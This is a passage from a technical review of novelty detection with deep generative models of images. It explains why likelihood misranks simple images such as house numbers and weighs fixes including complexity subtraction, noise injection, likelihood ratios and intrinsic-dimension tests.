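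On CIFAR-10 test images, the actual false-alarm rate was close to the chosen one, but the guarantee is much looser. With 5,000 images and 95% confidence, it allows a threshold set for 1% false alarms to have a true rate of almost 16%. Reducing that margin to one percentage point would take about a million images. The larger of the margin's two terms looks avoidable, since the second half of the images measures the finished score directly. Without that term, the margin for 5,000 images would be about 2.7 points.

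This kind of calibration works for any score, including plain likelihood, but its guarantee covers only new images from the same source as the held-out ones. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar images the test accepts as familiar. To draw any conclusions about unfamiliar images, Bomatter and colleagues have to assume a particular form for the unfamiliar data.

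## Subtracting input complexity (from September 2019)

Photos of house numbers are simpler than most photographs, often showing just a few digits on a plain wall. Serrà and colleagues argued that this simplicity is the main reason such images get high likelihoods. They proposed measuring each image's complexity with an ordinary file compressor and subtracting it from the novelty score. The correction works on single images and needs no second model.

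### Likelihood and simplicity

Serrà and colleagues also scored their 12 image sets with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. As in the running example, flat colours had the highest likelihood and random noise the lowest. The next highest were Omniglot, MNIST and FashionMNIST, whose greyscale images are mostly black. The next lowest were traffic signs and TinyImageNet, which are colourful and have busy backgrounds.

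To vary complexity in a controlled way, they started with images of random noise, divided each into square blocks, and gave every pixel in a block the block's average colour. Blocks one pixel wide leave the noise unchanged, while blocks 32 pixels wide turn the whole image into one flat colour. The likelihood under Glow rose steadily as the blocks grew.

They concluded that complexity must be responsible, since only the block size had changed. But averaging also reduces contrast. When the blocks are 32 pixels wide, each colour value is the mean of 1,024 random ones, so its standard deviation falls from about 74 to about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, and every image is nearly the same mid-grey. Nalisnick and colleagues had already found that greying an image raises its likelihood, so this experiment can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of low variance.

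Two of the 12 image sets do separate them. Each image in the constant-colour set has one random colour throughout, while a noise image has a new random colour at every pixel. The two sets therefore have the same mean and variance at any single pixel position. Summed over the 1,024 positions as in the earlier comparison, that variance is 85.3 per channel, more than CIFAR-10's 59 to 68. Pixel variances alone would predict a low likelihood for both sets, yet the constant-colour set has the highest likelihood of all and the noise set has the lowest. The sets differ only in how their pixels relate to each other, and a compressor exploits those relationships.

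The natural definition of complexity is Kolmogorov's, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image. No algorithm can compute this in general, but a lossless compressor gives an upper bound. For an image $x$ with $d$ values that compresses to $|C(x)|$ bits, the complexity estimate is

$$L(x)=\frac{|C(x)|}{d},$$

in bits per dimension. Serrà and colleagues tried three compressors (PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF) and left file headers out of the count. Across all the image sets, the correlation between $L$ and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Complexity thus accounts for 81% to 92% of the variance in the first case and 56% to 61% in the second. Flat colours and pure noise probably inflate these figures, because they stretch the range far beyond that of real images. Rao and Moyer's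 correlations within single data sets avoid this problem and are still about 0.8 to 0.9.

Serrà and colleagues suggest that compressed size could replace the likelihood with almost the same result. This is true for house numbers, where compressed size gives an AUROC of 0.077 and Glow's likelihood gives 0.083, but not for faces or traffic signs. CelebA has an AUROC of 0.414 with compressed size and 0.621 with likelihood, so its faces tend to be slightly simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs but also less probable. Traffic signs show the same pattern, at 0.356 and 0.609. These images are less probable than their simplicity would suggest, and the correction uses this discrepancy.

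### The score

The score is the negative log-likelihood minus the complexity estimate, both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x)=-\tfrac1d\log_2 p(x)-L(x).$$

A high value marks an unfamiliar image. Serrà and colleagues point out that this is another likelihood ratio. A code that spends $|C(x)|$ bits on an image corresponds to a distribution $p_0$ with $p_0(x)=2^{-|C(x)|}$, just as a model that assigns $p(x)$ could compress the image to about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Substituting this gives

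$$d\,S(x)=\log_2\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The compressor thus replaces the background model. It is designed for images in general, so it requires no training or choice of noise rate.

The example in the table compares a house number with a busy street photograph containing a truck, both scored by a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The house number's 2.39 is the average for SVHN in the 2018 experiments. The truck's likelihood and both compressed sizes are invented. Each image takes up 3,072 bytes uncompressed.

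| Image | Negative log-likelihood (bits per dimension) | Compressed size (bytes) | $L$ (bits per dimension) | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House number (unfamiliar) | 2.39 | 1,000 | 2.60 | −0.21 |
| Truck in a street (familiar) | 4.50 | 2,150 | 5.60 | −1.10 |

By plain likelihood, the truck looks far more novel than the house number. The adjusted score reverses the order because the model needs far fewer bits than the compressor to encode the truck, but only slightly fewer to encode the house number.

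The score also handles both extremes of the running example. A flat frame from a failed camera compresses to almost nothing, so there is little to subtract and $S$ stays around zero or above. Random noise doesn't compress, so $L$ is about 8, and a model trained on photographs needs more than 8 bits per dimension to encode it. In the experiments, the score reached an AUROC of 1.000 on both types of image with every compressor.

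### Zero as a threshold

A gate needs a threshold, and zero is a natural choice for this ratio. If the compressor and the model are equally plausible beforehand, $S>0$ means that the compressor explains the image better. Serrà and colleagues list this rule as one of four options, along with ranking images without a threshold, setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores on familiar data, and tuning it on data known to be unfamiliar. They expected the compressor to do better than the model on any unfamiliar image, simple or complex.

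In the invented example, the zero rule accepts the house number. The image's score of −0.21 amounts to about −658 bits in total, so the model's probability is $2^{658}$ times the compressor's. No reasonable change to the starting odds would lead to rejection.

Judging by published compression figures, real images seem to behave the same way. *Integer Discrete Flows and Lossless Compression* (2019) reports that CIFAR-10 takes 4.37 bits per dimension with FLIF, 5.20 with JPEG2000, 5.89 with PNG and 3.35 with Glow. Familiar photographs would therefore average well below zero, at about −1.0 with FLIF and −2.5 with PNG. The same paper also applies a flow trained on small ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10, so average scores can be calculated for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

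| Compressor | Average $S$, ImageNet (familiar) | Average $S$, CIFAR-10 (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| FLIF | −0.91 | −0.77 |
| JPEG2000 | −2.30 | −1.60 |
| PNG | −2.24 | −2.29 |

All six averages are negative, so the zero rule would accept the average unfamiliar photograph with any of these compressors. With PNG, the unfamiliar photographs look slightly more familiar than the familiar ones. The two sets are hard to tell apart because both contain everyday photographs, but a robot in a new building would face a similar case. A general-purpose compressor is much worse at compressing small photographs than a neural network, even one trained on other photographs. A percentile of the scores on familiar data is a safer threshold than zero because it doesn't depend on how good the compressor is overall.

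The units of the running example's log-likelihoods are also uncertain, because the table they come from gives none. Serrà and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that they use bits per dimension, but 2.21 is low for CIFAR-10, where the PixelCNN that Zhang and colleagues trained averaged 3.12. If the figures are in nats, 2.21 corresponds to 3.19 bits, and all the distances in the running example should be 44% larger. This mix-up would not change the AUROCs of plain likelihood, but it would change those of $S$ if it had also entered the score, because subtracting bits from nats gives complexity 1.44 times its intended weight.

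### Detection results

The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

| Unfamiliar data | Glow, plain likelihood | Glow, $S$ | PixelCNN++, plain likelihood | PixelCNN++, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
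| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 (test images) | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

Subtracting input complexity improves the detection of faces, which the two-tailed score made worse. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the sets closest to CIFAR-10, the subtraction helps Glow somewhat, but for PixelCNN++ it makes almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and worsens detection on TinyImageNet. Some classes in these sets overlap with CIFAR-10, so a perfect result isn't possible.

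Serrà and colleagues used *training* images as the familiar class, and the last row shows that Glow's score partly separates even new CIFAR-10 photographs from them, with an AUROC of 0.618. Glow has probably overfitted its training images slightly, which raises the AUROC of every unfamiliar set. A gate has to separate unfamiliar images from new familiar ones. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal width, the AUROCs against new CIFAR-10 photographs would be about 0.91 for SVHN, 0.79 for CelebA and 0.63 for CIFAR-100. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the gate would detect roughly 60% of the SVHN images, 30% of the CelebA images and 12% of the CIFAR-100 images.

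Among the generative methods that Serrà and colleagues compared, only WAIC beat Glow with FLIF, and other groups could not reproduce WAIC's figures. As described earlier, the comparison also understates the performance of Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test.

Goodier and Campbell extended the idea to diffusion models in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023). A diffusion model's bound on the likelihood is a sum over noise levels, and they found that an input's complexity strongly affects the low-noise terms. They used this finding to build a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio and reported results comparable to the best generative methods.

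### The choice of compressor

The score requires a choice of compressor, although Serrà and colleagues describe it as free of parameters. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was near-perfect with FLIF (0.997), lower with PNG (0.841) and about chance with JPEG2000 (0.493). With PixelCNN++, the figures were 0.967, 0.821 and 0.687. The paper mentions only "a few isolated cases" of large differences and leaves them to future work.

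The three formats exploit different kinds of regularity. PNG preprocesses the pixels and then applies DEFLATE, a general algorithm that shortens repeated byte strings. JPEG2000 uses a wavelet transform, which captures some local image statistics, as *Lossless Image Compression through Super-Resolution* (2020) explains. FLIF is more sophisticated and builds decision trees to predict pixel values. Its files were 43% smaller than PNG's on average, according to *Lossless Compression with Latent Variable Models* (2021). JPEG2000 probably failed on MNIST because wavelets suit smooth photographs better than sharp white strokes on black. If a digit compresses badly, the method treats it as complex, subtracts too much and fails to flag it as novel.

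But JPEG2000 is not always the worst choice. The table shows AUROCs for $S$ with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar data | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

Choosing the best compressor for a given kind of unfamiliar image would require examples of that kind. Serrà and colleagues avoid this by running several compressors on each image and using the smallest output. FLIF's output was nearly always the smallest, so this made no clear difference to their results.

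A compressor fitted to the familiar data might do better still. Zhang and colleagues' ratio replaces FLIF with a local model, which predicts each pixel from its near neighbours. They turned this model into a compressor that produced smaller files than PNG and FLIF. Their ratio scored 0.949 on CelebA, compared with 0.776 for PixelCNN++ and FLIF, although the two groups trained different networks.

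#### A gain that may come from the compressor

Serrà and colleagues also report that larger models tend to detect novel inputs better. Their evidence is a table, labelled as using PNG, that compares three sizes of Glow. However, its last column matches the full-size model's FLIF results to the third decimal on every image set. The table below shows that column beside the same model's PNG results.

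| Unfamiliar data | 2 blocks of 16 steps | 3 blocks of 16 steps | 3 blocks of 32 steps, as published | 3 blocks of 32 steps, PNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.765 | 0.783 | 0.950 | 0.787 |
| CelebA | 0.741 | 0.794 | 0.863 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.641 | 0.685 | 0.736 | 0.683 |
| Traffic signs | 0.946 | 0.957 | 0.931 | 0.953 |

If the first two columns use PNG, doubling the steps from 16 to 32 changed almost nothing, and the jump from 0.783 to 0.950 on SVHN came from switching to FLIF. Adding a third block still helped a little. Someone building a gate would then gain more from a better compressor than from a bigger model.

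### Adding noise instead of subtracting complexity

A more recent method changes the image rather than the likelihood formula. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) introduces Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), which adds random noise to each input, with more noise for inputs that look less familiar. Noise makes an image more complex and so lowers its likelihood.

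They start from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let $P$ be the distribution of the familiar data, $Q$ that of the unfamiliar data and $P_\theta$ the model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log P_\theta]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\Vert P_\theta)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\Vert P_\theta)+\mathbb{H}(Q)-\mathbb{H}(P),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\mathbb{H}$ the entropy. The left side should be positive. If the unfamiliar data have much lower entropy than the familiar data, it can be negative even for an accurate model. Adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the unfamiliar data raises their entropy, and Kim and Yoon prove that the left side is then at least

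$$\frac d2\log\!\left(e^{\frac2d\mathbb{H}(Q)}+2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right)-\mathbb{H}(P)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\Vert P_\theta),$$

which grows with $\sigma$. Very little noise is enough. When they added noise only to SVHN images, the AUROC of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 approached 1 once $\sigma$ exceeded about 0.01, or between two and three grey levels out of 256.

A real gate doesn't know which images are unfamiliar, so SPEM uses a separate network to estimate it:

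1. Pass the familiar training images through ResNet-152, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting feature vectors.
2. For a new image, find the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between its feature vector and any stored one.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to the image, where $\alpha$ is 0.4.
4. Compute the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image, and treat a low value as a sign of novelty.

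Kim and Yoon also tested SPEM-noise, a variant that discards the image after step 2 and gives the flow only Gaussian noise whose strength depends on $\lambda$. The table gives AUROCs for ResFlow, another normalizing flow. The complexity score uses PNG, and the last column uses $\lambda$ alone, without any flow.

| Familiar / unfamiliar data | Plain likelihood | Complexity score | SPEM | SPEM-noise | $\lambda$ alone |
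|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM does far better than the complexity score, which makes results much worse in the last row. But SPEM also uses a network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, and $\lambda$ alone does at least as well in every row. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and do not claim that SPEM beats $\lambda$.

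#### What the noise-only result means

In SPEM-noise the flow never receives the image, yet the familiar inputs still get higher likelihoods. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy rather than meaning governs how a flow ranks inputs. Their result fits the correlations found by Serrà and colleagues, since the flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood even though noise of either strength depicts nothing.

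This result is not evidence that the flow can recognise novelty, because all the information about the image is in the strength of the noise, which ResNet-152 determines. A noise sample has 3,072 random values, enough to recover its strength to within about 1%. If the flow's likelihood falls steadily as the noise gets stronger, ranking inputs by likelihood is almost the same as ranking them by $\lambda$. The last two columns of the table never differ by more than 0.007, which is consistent with this. Measuring the standard deviation of the noise directly should work just as well.

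This also explains why discarding the image can improve detection. A house number's own likelihood is misleadingly high, and discarding the image removes it from the score. Kim and Yoon prove a version of this. Whenever plain likelihood ranks the two data sets the wrong way round, SPEM-noise separates the average likelihoods better than SPEM does, provided the flow's log-likelihood is smooth enough and the noise is weak enough.

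To show that the flow can contribute to detection, Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with random numbers that were only slightly higher for familiar images. With SVHN as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, these numbers alone had an AUROC of 0.759, and SPEM raised it to 0.816. However, plain likelihood with the same kind of flow scores 0.997 on that pair, so adding the weak similarity signal made detection much worse.

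They also tested the method on MNIST digits with 15 kinds of damage. SPEM matched or beat $\lambda$ on 11 of them, but its AUROC was never more than 0.01 higher. Both scored above 0.99 on fog and blur. On rotated digits, which are about as complex as upright ones, SPEM scored 0.618 and $\lambda$ 0.620.

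## Explanations since 2020 of why likelihood misranks unfamiliar data

The correlation between likelihood and simplicity is strong, but it doesn't explain why a network trained on photographs should assign higher likelihood to simple images. Later work attributes this to the network's architecture, the data, or the geometry of densities. The cause affects which correction should work.

### Local pixel correlations

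Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the flows. Glow and its predecessor RealNVP consist mainly of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two sets of values, leaves one set $x_{\mathrm{id}}$ unchanged and transforms the other:

$$y_{\mathrm{change}}=\big(x_{\mathrm{change}}+t(x_{\mathrm{id}})\big)\odot e^{s(x_{\mathrm{id}})}.$$

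A small network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from the unchanged values. The log-likelihood includes the sum of the scale values as the layer's volume term, so training favours larger $s$. But a large scale also makes the noise vector longer and so less probable, unless the shift has first cancelled most of $x_{\mathrm{change}}$. For that, $-t$ has to be a good prediction of the values being changed. An image therefore gets a high likelihood whenever the layers can predict one set of its pixels from the other.

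RealNVP's first layers split the image in a checkerboard pattern, so each changed pixel has unchanged neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a layer can predict the changed pixels well from their neighbours alone. This works on almost any smooth image. A RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST's clothing images accurately predicted the missing pixels of MNIST digits. Large patches of one colour are especially easy to predict, which would explain the high likelihood of house numbers.

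Kirichenko and colleagues found a second shortcut by splitting the image into a top and a bottom half. In a network trained on clothing, the second layer reconstructed the top of a digit almost perfectly, although such a network has no way to infer the top from the bottom. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in its changes to the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it.

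They then changed the coupling layers to make both shortcuts harder to use. One change was a mask that updates each quarter of the image from the previous quarter, so that information has to pass through several layers before returning to where it started. The other was a bottleneck that compresses the small network's signal to $l$ numbers. With FashionMNIST as the familiar data, the unmodified flow gave MNIST the higher likelihood. With a bottleneck of $l=50$ or $l=10$, MNIST's likelihood fell far below FashionMNIST's, which did not change. The changes worked less well on colour images. With CelebA as the familiar data, SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood under either change.

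Kirichenko and colleagues say the properties that let flows generate realistic images can harm detection. They show samples from the modified flows but don't measure sample quality, so it is unknown how much the modifications reduce it. A gate never has to generate images, so its builder might accept worse samples.

They also prove that high likelihood on the training images cannot by itself prevent the paradox. Given any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density exists that agrees with the first on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the unfamiliar ones. The architecture and training procedure determine which of these densities the network learns. Flows can separate image sets, since a RealNVP trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA did so. However, it gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so this training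 did not carry over to another kind of unfamiliar image.

This explanation favours likelihood ratios. If the shortcuts work on nearly all smooth images, a second model that uses the same shortcuts should cancel their effect. Zhang and colleagues' local model, which uses only nearby pixels, comes close to doing this directly. There is less reason to expect an ensemble of flows to help much, because the flows would all learn the same shortcuts.

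### Divergence and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put the cause in the data. They start from the identity behind Kim and Yoon's noise method. For a single data set with distribution $Q$ and a model $P_\theta$ with density $p_\theta$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\Vert P_\theta)-\mathbb{H}(Q).$$

The divergence measures how badly the model fits $Q$, and the entropy measures how varied the data are. Novelty detection needs only the divergence, but the likelihood contains both terms.

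Two one-dimensional Gaussians show how low entropy can outweigh a poor fit. Suppose the familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which the model has learnt perfectly. The unfamiliar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. All values in the table are in nats.

| | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.42 | −0.88 |
| Divergence from the model | 0 | 1.93 |
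| Average log-likelihood | −1.42 | −1.05 |
| Average log-ratio, background with mean 0 and deviation 2 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Average log-ratio, background with mean 0.5 and deviation 0.5 | 1.31 | −0.80 |

The model fits the unfamiliar data badly, with a divergence of 1.93, but their entropy is 2.30 lower, so they end up 0.37 ahead. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.)

The Glow figures from 2018 allow a rough version of this calculation for images. If each model's result on its own data is used as an estimate of that data's entropy, SVHN's entropy (2.057 bits per dimension) is about 1.41 lower than CIFAR-10's (3.464). The CIFAR-10 model's poorer fit to SVHN offsets only 0.33 of that difference. The model therefore assigns SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, by 1.08 bits per dimension, mostly because SVHN's images vary less.

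Subtracting the log-likelihood under a background model $R$ with density $r$ removes the entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{r(x)}\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\Vert R)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\Vert P_\theta).$$

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer this as a reason why likelihood ratios, including the complexity score, succeed. But their explanation also requires the background model to fit the unfamiliar data at least about as well as the familiar data. In the last two rows of the table, the broad background fits the familiar data much better than the unfamiliar data, and the ratio still ranks the unfamiliar data higher. The narrower background fits the unfamiliar data slightly better, and the ratio gets the order right. Schirrmeister and colleagues' mismatched pair, a Glow divided by a PixelCNN++, probably failed for the same reason as the broad background.

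The identity also shows a weakness of typicality tests, which use the entropy of the familiar data but not that of the incoming data. If the unfamiliar data in the example cluster around 0.995 instead of 0.5, their average log-likelihood is exactly −1.42, the same as for familiar data, so the test misses them.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also derive a bound for single inputs rather than averages. If the average gap is $\mu$ and the variances of the two sets' log-likelihoods sum to $\sigma^2$, an unfamiliar input gets a higher likelihood than a familiar one with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the running example, the gap is about 1 bit per dimension and the standard deviations are about 0.5, so the bound is only about 50%. The observed rate is higher, with house numbers getting a higher likelihood than photographs in 92% of pairs.

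The paper contains no experiments, partly because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. It also notes a problem with its explanation. If no unfamiliar image could occur in the familiar data, a perfect model would give all of them zero density, whatever their entropy. Real models give them some density, so poor fit may be part of the cause.

### High density in a tiny volume

In 2024, Kamkari and colleagues explained geometrically how a model can assign high density to images it never generates. These images may lie in a region with so little volume that it holds almost no probability.

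For an extreme example, suppose that a model of 3,072-dimensional images is a mixture of two Gaussians. The main one has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The second has a probability of only $10^{-50}$ and a standard deviation of 1 in 2,972 directions and 0.1 in the other 100. Its narrowness multiplies its peak density by $10^{100}$, so even when weighted by its probability, its peak is $10^{50}$ times as high as the main Gaussian's. Yet in practice, nobody sampling from the model would ever see an image from the second Gaussian.

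Local intrinsic dimension measures this narrowness as, roughly, the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while staying among images that are similar under the model. A picture of a plain wall has fewer such directions than a busy street scene. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) describes Kamkari and colleagues' detector as a pair of thresholds, one on likelihood and one on local intrinsic dimension. Such a detector can reject random noise because its likelihood is low, and can also reject a uniform image because its dimension is low.

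This is consistent with the typicality argument that high density does not mean high probability. However, it uses the density's shape around an input, so it could detect a simple image whose likelihood is average. It also supports accounting for complexity, but as a separate measurement rather than a number to subtract.

### Where flows place simple images

In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) propose that flows map simple images closer to the centre of the noise distribution, where density is highest. They trained five kinds of flow on CIFAR-10 and tested each on pooled noise and on photographs they had smoothed or made noisier. In all ten combinations of flow and test set, the noise term of the log-likelihood rose as complexity fell. The volume term also rose in the three flows where it can vary.

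The hypothesis explains an odd pattern in the shell test, which checks whether a noise vector lies at the expected distance from the centre. On pooled noise, the test's AUROC was 1.00 for blocks one pixel wide, fell to 0.37 at four pixels, and rose back to 1.00 at 32 pixels. This would fit vectors that start outside the shell, pass through it as the images become simpler, and end up inside. House numbers scored 0.48 because their vectors lie on the shell. They needn't lie there in every flow, since Choi and colleagues' Glow models didn't place even familiar images on the shell.

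As a remedy, Osada and colleagues fit a mixture of Gaussians to two numbers for each familiar image, its complexity and its noise term. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a flow called ResFlow, this gave an AUROC of 0.935 on SVHN and 0.999 on CelebA. In their tests, subtracting complexity alone worked on SVHN (0.941) but not on CelebA (0.528). With SVHN as the familiar data, subtraction scored only 0.081 on CIFAR-10, probably because it removed too much from the scores of complex photographs. Their WAIC results, 0.748 on SVHN and 0.340 on CelebA, again fell short of the near-perfect scores originally reported for that method.

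In an earlier explanation that also concerns the noise distribution, *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) point out that real data often form separate clusters, such as shoes and shirts, while the usual noise is a single Gaussian. A continuous mapping from one Gaussian to several clusters has to put some density in the gaps between them. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for familiar points and −4.87 for points in the gap. When they gave the flow a noise distribution with two peaks, the average for points in the gap fell to −40.11.

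The same change lowered the likelihood of MNIST under a Glow trained on trousers and trainers from FashionMNIST. But models trained on only one of these classes, with ordinary noise, also gave MNIST too high a likelihood, so a mismatch in the number of clusters can't be the whole cause. The method also requires sorting the training images into groups in advance, and Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets because a full data set would need many clusters.

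### One ranking across many networks

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, asked whether the preference for simple images goes beyond models designed to estimate density. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several networks and compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

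Some of the networks supply a likelihood directly, including Glow, PixelCNN++ and iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image one element at a time. I-JEPA and DINOv2 learn image features and have no built-in likelihood, so Lu and colleagues generalised a flow's volume term by summing the logarithms of the nonzero singular values of the network's Jacobian matrix. These values measure how strongly the network stretches space around an image. They combined this sum with a simple density over the features.

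Most of the networks ranked the images similarly, from simple to complex. The ranking from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.89 with that of PixelCNN++ and 0.75 with that of iGPT. Ranking the images by JPEG file size, from smallest to largest, gave correlations of 0.90 with PixelCNN++, 0.76 with the diffusion model, 0.73 with iGPT and 0.58 with I-JEPA. The exception was DINOv2, whose ranking had correlations near zero with those of PixelCNN++, the diffusion model and iGPT. Lu and colleagues suspect that enlarging the tiny photographs to the size DINOv2 expects disrupted its ranking. On larger ImageNet photographs of eagles, its ranking had correlations of about 0.55 with those of I-JEPA and the diffusion model.

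They then retrained three models on only the lowest-density tenth of the training images, and again on only the single lowest-density image. The table shows how closely the new rankings matched those of the fully trained models. Where it gives two values, they come from different points in training.

| Training images | iGPT | PixelCNN++ | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-density tenth | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |
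| One image | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.89, 0.84 |
| None | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

A Glow model trained on one busy photograph still assigns higher likelihood to simple images, whereas PixelCNN++ trained on one image seems to assign higher likelihood to images with similar colours and textures. The last row suggests that part of Glow's bias towards simple images comes from its architecture, while the other two models acquire the bias during training.

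Models in an ensemble would therefore tend to make the same mistakes, even if their architectures differed. WAIC could still work, because two models can rank images identically yet assign them different likelihoods.

Lu and colleagues also say that correcting for complexity leaves the preference for simple images intact, because a Glow score combined with JPEG size still had a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. This result needs checking because the paper defines its JPEG measure as the *negative* of the file length, and adding that to a log-likelihood would strengthen the preference. Such a sign error would produce a correlation near 1. JPEG also discards detail, unlike the compressors that Serrà and colleagues used, so its files may be too small to cancel the effect.

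As in Kim and Yoon's experiment, faint noise lowered SVHN's likelihood below CIFAR-10's under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but the total pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 grey levels out of 255. SVHN's variance remained well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so the pixel variances compared in the 2018 second-order argument can't explain the reversal. The local-correlation account can explain it, because even slight noise makes a smooth patch harder to predict from its neighbours.

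### Where the explanations fit together and where they conflict

The entropy and local-correlation accounts explain different parts of the problem. The entropy identity shows that house numbers start with a large likelihood advantage. It doesn't explain why a model of photographs fits house numbers so well that it needs only 0.33 extra bits per dimension to encode them. If neighbouring pixels are correlated in much the same way in both sets, we would expect that number to be small.

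The accounts differ on the role of architecture. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the paradox to how coupling layers work, but Osada and colleagues point out that PixelCNN shows the same paradox without them. Lu and colleagues' results extend this objection to networks of very different designs. Architecture still matters, because the bottleneck reversed the ranking on FashionMNIST. Plausibly, many architectures can exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and coupling layers are one way of doing so.

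Osada and colleagues also give the noise term more importance than other results support, arguing that the pull towards the centre makes any flow's likelihood untrustworthy. In Lu and colleagues' Glow, the ranking by likelihood had a correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term but only 0.588 with the noise term. The volume term can't be essential either, since the paradox also appeared in the 2018 experiments with a constant-volume Glow. The preference can evidently appear in either term, so a detector that uses only one may miss it.

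The explanations disagree most deeply about whether a better model would help. The entropy and intrinsic-dimension accounts allow the paradox even under a perfect model. But a Glow trained on one photograph is clearly a poor model of that photograph's distribution, and it assigns higher likelihood to unseen simple images because of how the network generalises.

### Tables of measurements

Most of this evidence comes from images, but many agents observe only a few numbers, such as speeds, joint angles and temperatures. Kirichenko and colleagues tested RealNVP on two physics data sets, one with 15 measurements per example and the other with 50. The familiar class had the higher average likelihood every time, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88, but the two classes overlapped considerably.

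Kim and colleagues object that overlap may only mean that a task is hard, so they judge likelihood against other detectors. Let $A_0$ be the AUROC of plain likelihood and $A_1,\dots,A_k$ those of $k$ other methods. They count a case as a genuine inversion if

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \mathbf{1}\{A_i>A_0\}>\beta\quad\text{and}\quad\min_{i:\,A_i>A_0}(A_i-A_0)>\gamma.$$

The criterion is met when more than a share $\beta$ of the other methods each do better by more than $\gamma$. Glow meets it easily on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, since its AUROC was 0.064 while classifier-based methods exceeded 0.90.

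They applied it to all 47 tabular data sets in ADBench, a public collection for anomaly detection, using a simple flow called NICE and 13 other methods. They varied $\beta$ from 8/13 to 12/13 and $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.6 and found no inversion. These settings favour likelihood, because a case would not count as an inversion even if likelihood scored 0.65 and every other method scored 0.90. The second condition also uses a minimum, so one method with a tiny lead can prevent a case from counting. This happened on a data set about yeast, where likelihood scored 0.465 and seven methods beat it, one of them by only 0.0002.

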